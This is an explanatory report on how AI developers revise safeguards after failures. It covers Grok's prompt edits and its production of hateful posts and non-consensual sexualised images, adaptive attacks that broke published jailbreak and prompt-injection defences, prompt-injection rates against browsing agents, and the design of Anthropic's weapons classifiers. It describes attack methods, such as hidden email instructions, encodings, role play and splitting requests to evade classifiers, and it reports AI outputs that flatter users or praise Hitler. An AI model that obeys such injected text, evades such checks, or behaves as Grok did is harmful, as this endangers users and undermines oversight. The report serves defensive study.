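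At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI called the edit unauthorised, restored the previous prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, review changes more strictly and keep a monitoring team on duty around the clock. By 21 May, Grok was drawing on mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the topic.

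The precautions did not prevent a worse failure seven weeks later. By 7 July, xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. At about 11 that night, a code update also gave Grok old instructions that xAI had retired. Over the next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line and switched off Grok's text replies, 16 hours after the update. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, which would be a check outside the prompt.

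xAI then looked for the cause by removing instructions and watching what changed. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, it blamed three of the retired lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and two told it to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human. In a thread full of extremists, Grok matched the extremists. Better training in the instruction hierarchy would not have helped, because the developer's own instruction was what gave the other posts their influence. xAI said that it deleted the old code and restructured the system.

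The first line xAI removed, the "politically incorrect" one, was not among those it eventually blamed. Neumann and colleagues found in the published prompt history that xAI deleted it on 9 July and added a milder version three days later. xAI had started publishing its prompts because of the May incident, but the history did not include the instructions behind the July one. Willison noticed that the line about offending people was missing from it.

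The prompt may have triggered Grok's behaviour without being its whole cause. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to a prompt doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so Grok's safety training must already have been looser. 80,000 Hours also mentions evidence that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model behind the chatbot that weekend. Musk seems to have reached a similar view. A few hours after Grok's replies came back, he said that xAI had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the prompt and was giving up on that approach.

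xAI nevertheless went back to the prompt within days. Its new model, Grok 4, searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI edited the prompt on 13 and 15 July, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity. A note in the prompt said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder reported. The line about identity was still in the Grok 4 prompt that *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduced in September.

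Under the counting rules used here, xAI revised Grok's prompt safeguards six times between February and July, once for each failure. Two of those failures, the instruction to ignore sources and the searches for Musk's opinions, involved political bias more than harmful output. Excluding them leaves four revisions. The return of the "politically incorrect" wording was a separate loosening of the safeguards. Developers can edit a prompt in minutes, so a bad edit can also break a chatbot that quickly. Three of the six failures came from xAI's own changes to the instructions.

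The Decoder reports that the New York Times put the same questions to Grok under different system prompts and found that, by 11 July, xAI's edits had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. Its answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left, so the edits, though quick and easy to make, did not override everything the model had learned.

Publishing the prompts did not end unexplained changes either. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found that in October 2025, Grok 4's website gave a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science ratings from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, the ratings all fell between 70 and 75. Through the developer API, the average was 24.8 both times, so the change was probably in the website's settings and not in the model. Musk had shared a post about a system prompt update, but xAI documented nothing. This episode is left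 out of the count because there is no sign that xAI was responding to a failure, but it makes it harder to trust that the count is complete.

### Grok's image editing, January 2026

Around the turn of 2026, X users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. In principle, the company could use payment details to identify subscribers who misused the tools. Critics told Fortune that the limit did not solve the problem. People could also still make images without subscribing by using the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

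Five days later, xAI announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026) reports that the restriction covered subscribers too, and that xAI would block such images in places where they were illegal. xAI did not say whether it had used prompt instructions, a classifier or something else. Musk invited people to try to break the measures.

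People did so almost at once. TechSpot (2026) reports that The Verge found users in Britain, where the block applied, could still undress women in pictures through X's and Grok's apps and websites, even with free accounts. Nine journalists then ran a larger test for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and each other in clothes and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented.

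| Test dates | Requests | Images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The journalists used no clever jailbreaks. In 31 of the first 45 successes, they had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time, so safeguards that could handle this kind of request already existed elsewhere.

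The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and xAI did not answer questions about whether it had adjusted anything. The restrictions had more effect on the public Grok account, which no longer produced images in such large numbers, but they moved much of the problem to a chatbot whose answers only the user sees.

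Grok's image editing therefore had two revisions by the end of January, first the subscriber limit and then the measures of 14 January. In the chatbot, the second revision did not meet even the lowest standard, because the original kind of request still worked most of the time.

### Are prompt fixes later replaced?

The four cases only partly support the expectation that a developer will patch the prompt first and later replace the patch with retraining or an outside filter.

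| Case | Revisions | First remedy | Latest remedy described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 1, plus 4 loosenings | Five-turn limit, for 4 days | Ten-turn limit |
| GPT-4o | 1 | Prompt edit, alone for less than a day | Earlier version of the model |
| Grok's text answers | 4 to 6, plus 1 loosening | Prompt edit | Prompt edits, with a fix to the model promised |
| Grok's image editing | 2 | Subscriber limit, for 5 days | Unspecified technical measures and blocking by country |

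Prompt edits were quick. OpenAI made one about two days after it finished releasing the faulty GPT-4o update, and xAI made one for Grok 4 within four days of the model's launch. But only the GPT-4o case clearly followed the whole expected sequence. xAI responded to the July hate speech with prompt edits, code changes and a check on posts, and there is no public confirmation that the promised fix to Grok 4 replaced its prompt patches. In the Bing case, and perhaps in the image case, the developer went straight to a restriction outside the prompt.

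Whether a prompt edit worked seems to have depended more on where the fault came from than on how much time had passed. In May 2025 somebody put a bad instruction into Grok's prompt, and removing it fully fixed the fault. GPT-4o's flattery came largely from training, so OpenAI had to change the model. The death-penalty answers also came from the model, and a prompt edit blocked the obvious question but not its variants.

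Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and all of them made headlines, so prompt edits that worked for years without news coverage are probably missing. Moving a safeguard out of the prompt doesn't guarantee a better one. Two weeks after xAI announced its technological measures, Grok was still producing two out of every three images the journalists asked for.

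## How first versions fared against adaptive attackers, 2023–2026

Grok's image safeguards failed when journalists simply asked for prohibited images. Most published defences look far better because their inventors test them on a collection of known attacks and report that few or none succeed. This kind of test is static, meaning that nobody changes the attacks to suit the defence. In an adaptive evaluation, attackers keep revising the attack until it beats the defence or their budget runs out. First versions have often passed the static test and failed the adaptive one, a pattern researchers documented years before ChatGPT.

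### The precedent in image recognition

Attackers can make image recognition programs mistake one object for another by altering the picture. They find alterations that work by using the program's gradient, which measures how its output changes as each part of the picture changes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. These defences looked strong because the usual way of searching for the model's mistakes failed, but the model could still make the same mistakes. They identified three forms of this effect and developed attacks that overcame each.

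Later inventors tried to attack their own defences before publishing, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined, even though the inventors had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have beaten every defence, and the researchers concluded that an attack has to be fitted to each one by hand, so an inventor who fails to break a defence may not have tried the right attack.

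### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face prompt injections as well as jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported success rates near zero for attackers, but adaptive attacks succeeded much more often. MetaSecAlign, for instance, had let through only 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% when Nasr and colleagues ran that benchmark themselves.

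| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
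| Separate classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The figure for Data Sentinel is slightly different because it measures how accurately the hijacked model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. The attackers got past the defence in every case.

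Most of these attacks came from automated systems that generated attempts and revised the most promising ones based on the target's responses. The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

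These rates don't predict how often a real attack would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The automated attacker could also see how confident a classifier was in each verdict, which an outside attacker usually can't. The researchers still think classifiers are useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers, but none of the twelve defences held against an attacker with time, computing power and feedback.

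### Later tests and a survivor

Other groups have found the same gap, though not always as wide. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, by Zhan and colleagues, appeared some months before the work of Nasr and colleagues. Zhan's group tested eight published defences and bypassed each one more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

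*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. With one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones; with another, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest defences in the static test, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had achieved success rates between 71% and 96% against the same three defences, so the difference must come from the attackers, the models or the test tasks. A defence's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attack.

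A defence can also fail because of one design choice. JBShield checks the model's internals for two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and raises the alarm only if it finds both. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack that suppressed the first signal and left the second fully visible. The attack produced candidates for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 53.4% of those candidates succeeded.

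One defence survived in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which used an automated attacker to try to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations, over more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that survived was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This task suits a filter unusually well because the developer knows in advance which secrets must not get out, whereas nobody can list every answer that would help someone make mustard gas.

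Some newer defences have survived only their inventors' own attacks, or have not faced adaptive ones at all. *MINE* (2026) tests a defence that removes suspicious passages from documents against an attack designed with full knowledge of the method. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on a longer set. That is a good result for a first version, but all thirteen of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their inventors' tests. *RAISED* (2026) tries an adaptive attack tool that mostly failed to get started, but does not count this in its defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

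| Tested by | Defences | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 12 |
| *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses*, 2026 | 9 | All except the output filter |

In the first four rows, attackers got past 40 of 42 defences. The real survival rate is probably higher, because researchers choose which defences to attack and papers about failed attacks are harder to publish. Some defences may be counted twice, once in each 2025 row. Most of the 42 were research proposals that never protected a widely used product. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had a long public test, were not among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

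### Planning to patch

Peng and colleagues argued in 2024 that if a safeguard's first version will probably break, its developer can prepare to repair it quickly. They had seen attackers publicly break leading defences within hours of release. In their experiment, a retrained classifier blocked most later attacks, including variants of earlier ones.

Much of that protection came from the imitations used in retraining. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original strategies and the variants. When they added a thousand attempted imitations per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Filters that searched for telltale text patterns did nearly as well as the classifier against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect against variants. They resemble OpenAI's apparent fix for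 DAN, which stopped the old prompts but not reworded versions.

In the laboratory, one well-prepared revision can block most of a class of attacks, but in practice the developer first has to notice the failure. The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it and had time to respond before much harm was done. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer could cause substantial harm. They also leave open how well it would work against attackers who have studied the patching method.

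Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a classifier that screens requests to its customers' chatbots and the answers they give. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents has updated the classifier since April 2026. Once staff confirm that something harmful is getting through, the agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the classifier. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

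The researchers followed six of these updates in detail. Their score combines missed threats and false positives, and 100 is perfect.

| Threat, in order of repair | Original version | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
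| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update fixed the threat it targeted but did little against later ones. Sangfor's first five updates raised the score on mathematical disguises by only 11 points, and the sixth, which targeted them, raised it by another 28. The final version scored above 96 on all six threats, so the earlier fixes had lasted. It also scored above 92 on attacks that the team reproduced from published research, so it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's customer traffic.

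Sangfor had to respond to 15 new threats between April and June, about one every four days, and the system handled 14. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Counting one revision for each threat the system handled gives at least 14 revisions in about two months. Some of these, such as the one for gambling, taught the classifier a new subject rather than repairing a broken defence, so the count overstates how often attackers won. The test sets contain past attacks, and nobody reports what happened when an attacker adapted to the newest version.

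### Browsing agents: Anthropic

A browsing agent is a model that operates a web browser for its user. It can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, often while logged in to the user's accounts, so a prompt injection can do real damage. If the user asks the agent to reply to some emails, one of them might contain a hidden instruction to forward the rest to the attacker.

Anthropic announced a pilot of its agent, now called Claude in Chrome, in August 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first results. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In both cases the agent acted without asking for approval, a mode Anthropic didn't recommend. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate".

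In November 2025, Anthropic published results from a tougher test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Launch safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

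In the August test, the launch safeguards had cut the success rate by about half. They cut it by less than 25% against the adaptive attacker, and by only 5% with Opus 4.5. The November safeguards cut it by at least 80% with every model. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

Anthropic later tested the November safeguards against stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. It had retired its original test because none of the attacks in it still succeeded against its newest models, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which announced the release to all paying users in 2026. With Opus 4.5 and the best safeguards of November 2025, 16.7% of the new attacks succeeded, compared with 17.6% without safeguards. The earlier success rate of 1.4% had therefore depended heavily on the attacker that Anthropic used to measure it.

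Anthropic has since trained its models and detectors on more attacks and added a classifier that compares each action with what the user asked for. With these safeguards, no attack in the new test succeeded against three recent Claude models, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. The safeguards were therefore revised at least twice between the pilot and general release. Anthropic does not say whether the red-teamers could adapt their attacks to the new classifier. The two earlier versions also looked much better until the next test, so it is too early to say that this one has held.

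### Browsing agents: OpenAI

OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that users soon posted examples of successful prompt injections. OpenAI had already built a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins, another that requires the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites, and systems for responding quickly to attacks.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an update to the Atlas agent. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the agent, and this model had found a new class of prompt injection. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to send the user's boss a letter of resignation. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. This counts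 as one revision, but there were probably others, because OpenAI refers to its "latest" response cycle. It gave no attack success rates before or after the update, and wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's GPT-Red system, published in 2026, trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The company has released a robustness score of 0.963, but VentureBeat points out that this covers known attacks on one part of the system. The score isn't comparable to the 31.5% attack success rate that Anthropic published for one of its later models without safeguards. Anthropic's figure came from an attacker that adapted to the model across 129 browser environments.

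### Google's Gemini

Google has published the most detailed record of how its model's resistance changed, although its tests cover Gemini's use of tools such as email and calendars more than web browsing. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) first attacked Gemini 2.0 with no defences against prompt injection. In every setting, at least one attack method stole private information in more than 70% of test cases, and developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

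Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with the responses the model should have given. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when the attackers adapted to Gemini 2.5, their best method succeeded in 53.6% of cases involving email and 94.6% of those involving a calendar. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the improvement without the adaptive test.

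The new training worked better when combined with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, the combination cut the same attack method's success rate to 6.2%. The warning is awkward to use in a real product because people sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and broke all of them. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of any model. Google describes its defence of Gemini in Workspace, its office software, as a continuous process of finding new attacks and improving the safeguards, so the number of revisions since then is unknown.

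By autumn 2026, attacks taken from that competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used a group of 16 attacking AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

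| Defending model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Each newer model resisted more attacks than the one before. But Gemini 4 Argon, which looked perfect against attacking agents that ran on an older model, failed in a third of the scenarios when the agents ran on Argon itself and had more attempts. A developer who tests a safeguard only with today's models may therefore overestimate how well it will work once attackers have better ones.

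The test was harsher than real use because Google's researchers had switched off the protections outside the model, and because the attackers only had to trigger an unrelated action, usually a harmless one, which makes the attack look less suspicious. In a separate test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside protections on, a weaker attacker succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with two for an existing public attack tool.

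## Anthropic's classifiers against weapons questions, 2024 to early 2026

Hundreds of people have attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, many of them for money. Anthropic has published results for a series of versions, from a prototype in 2024 to a system in January 2026 that needs far less compute, making this the best publicly documented series of safeguards. The classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although some versions covered only one of these.

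Anthropic tried simpler methods first. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who developed the classifiers, found that training a model to resist attacks that had already succeeded did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as when the attacker switched from ordinary text to computer code. Their first classifiers were general-purpose language models with written instructions about what to block. After outside partners attacked these, the researchers moved to specially trained classifiers, partly because they could fix weaknesses in them systematically through training.

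### Turning written rules into training data

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of subjects that a classifier should block and subjects it should allow. In the chemical weapons version, purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden list and the chemistry of cooking is on the permitted one. Anthropic turns these rules into training data in four steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes questions for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
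2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Language models translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes.
4. Anthropic adds a stock of ordinary harmless questions and trains the classifiers on the whole collection.

When a new danger comes up, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. The permitted list mattered as much as the forbidden one. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples generated from it made the classifiers over 40% more robust at the same rate of false positives. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on little harmless chemistry starts to flag all chemistry. Its developer then has to make it less sensitive to keep false positives down, which lets more attacks through.

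After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a set limit. The user can therefore see something harmful before the classifier stops the answer. In a check of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks against a later version, this would have happened in 1.17% of cases.

### The prototype, 2024

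In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that Anthropic was starting a bounty programme for its safeguards. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* explains that participants would attack a system Anthropic had not yet released. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

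Anthropic's figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate by Sharma and colleagues, who put the most likely total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own reports, which may have been too high.

The participants were adaptive attackers with some advantages over real ones. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers had enough detail to count and let them try once more. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no single report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across several reports.

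One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a software error, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers. That is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but less fair when judging the whole safeguard, since an attacker would not care which part had failed.

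In most of the best reports, participants either reworded a question until its harmful purpose was hard to see or got the model to give very long answers that earned marks for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the marking scheme was the weakest part of the test and that many high-scoring answers would have been of little use to an attacker.

The researchers also used a simple calculation to show why partial answers matter less than they seem to. Suppose a weapons project has 50 steps and someone using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each one. The chance of finishing the project is 0.95^50, or about 8%. For the guarded model, the researchers took their best participant's results and assumed that the attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the other 40%, where the chance of success is 50%. The average is 77% per step, and 0.77^50 is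 about two in a million. The researchers present this only as an illustration, and in a real project someone who gets stuck can ask again. The calculation does explain why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which would restore the 95% chance at every step.

The prototype's main fault was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A safeguard that blocked everything would pass any red-teaming, so the prototype's good result is weak evidence of what a usable classifier could do.

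### A cheaper version and the public demo, February 2025

Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a much longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds for blocking. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, Claude's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, a difference of about 19 conversations, which was too small to be statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

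Chemists would have noticed the remaining false positives more than other users. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives, so the researchers attributed the problem mainly to the classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers against chemical weapons questions. It did not say whether these were exactly the lower-compute classifiers from the paper. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, one after another. Anthropic counts 339 participants, but its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows that this includes only people who got past the first question. They spent about 3,700 hours trying and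 had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to do so and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants, one of them a team of two, succeeded on the sixth and seventh days. One used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another's jailbreak borderline because it needed changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two used methods that were not general enough to qualify as universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

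The successful attacks used familiar methods: disguised text, role play, harmless substitutes for suspicious words, and injected instructions. Wei and colleagues had used encodings and role play against GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, so the classifiers had made old methods harder to use but had not eliminated them.

The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic marker told participants almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be weapon maker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have patched them. Even participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so their jailbreaks did not disable the safeguard completely.

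Each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. That is a lot for someone who is merely curious, but only about one working week for a determined attacker. Anthropic also points out that jailbroken answers contained less detail than those of an unguarded model. This was true for seven of the eight questions, but on the other, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. The gap probably makes jailbreaks look weaker than they were, because most participants moved on once they had a passing answer.

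### Deployment with Claude Opus 4, May 2025

The first classifiers from this lineage to protect a released model came with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but added them as a precaution because it could not rule this out. They were meant to stop the model from guiding someone through a long weapons project, not to hide isolated facts such as the formula of a nerve agent. At first they covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

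The new classifiers were smaller than those in the demo, and Anthropic wanted them to produce fewer false positives. It warned that they might therefore be less robust. To check, it replayed successful attacks from the first bounty programme. The prototype blocked 93.1% of them and the new classifiers blocked 98.3%. The test was static, so it did not include attacks adapted to the new classifiers.

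Just before the launch, Anthropic ran another bounty programme as an adaptive test of the new classifiers, which were guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). This programme and other red-teaming found several ways to extract weapons information, most of which produced poor answers. Anthropic had remedies "available" for all of them but did not list the remedies or say when it applied each one.

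Anthropic also tested whether one expert's jailbreak would help a beginner. It asked 24 people with a scientific education but no experience in biology to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. The unguarded-model group wrote significantly better plans than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, despite having an extra day. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would also fail to help beginners.

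Anthropic expected to keep repairing the classifiers after release. It tested Peng and colleagues' method, in which a language model writes imitations of known attacks, on about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty programme. Training on imitations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to train and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. False positives on one set of hard biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

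In the same document, Anthropic said it expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. Anthropic considered this acceptable because it believed that a weapons project would need help over weeks or months, so an attacker with access for a day or two would lose it before getting far. This argument fails for anyone who needs help only briefly, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was less sure of its protection in such cases.

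### Judging the answer together with the question

According to Anthropic, government testers in Britain and the United States attacked several versions of the classifiers on Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, before release. Anthropic also continued its own testing. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that red-teamers made 695,000 attempts against what they call the last-generation system and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, which worked on all eight questions.

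The safeguards checked questions and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by scattering a request in pieces or disguising the answer. For example, some got the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so the answer looked like harmless cookery when checked without the question.

The exchange classifier closes this gap. Cunningham and colleagues built it without special training by letting their existing type of input classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the answer as well. In 226,000 attempts, red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of them a universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to develop. The old output classifier was a smaller model, so having the larger one read every answer made the safeguard 50% more expensive.

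### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. In this two-stage cascade, the small classifier checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the larger classifier instead of blocking them, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Together with a newer main classifier and more efficient software, the cascade made the system use 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone.

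The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to process everything. The next step was to replace it with something that needed almost no compute.

As a language model works out its next token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe uses them to detect harmful content. It multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* that it has learned from examples, and adds up the results with a constant *b*:

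*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

It then converts this score into a probability of harm:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, a score of 3 means 95% and a score of −3 means 5%. The guarded model has already processed the conversation, so the probe does not have to process it separately. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

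A probe that scores every token can easily raise a false alarm over a single one. The researchers therefore trained it on the average score of the latest 16 tokens. Suppose 15 of them score −4 and one scores 8. The last score alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9% and stop a harmless answer, but the average is −3.25, which gives less than 4%. If all 16 tokens score 3, the average is also 3 and the probability remains 95%. In live use, the system keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, so it needs to store only one number.

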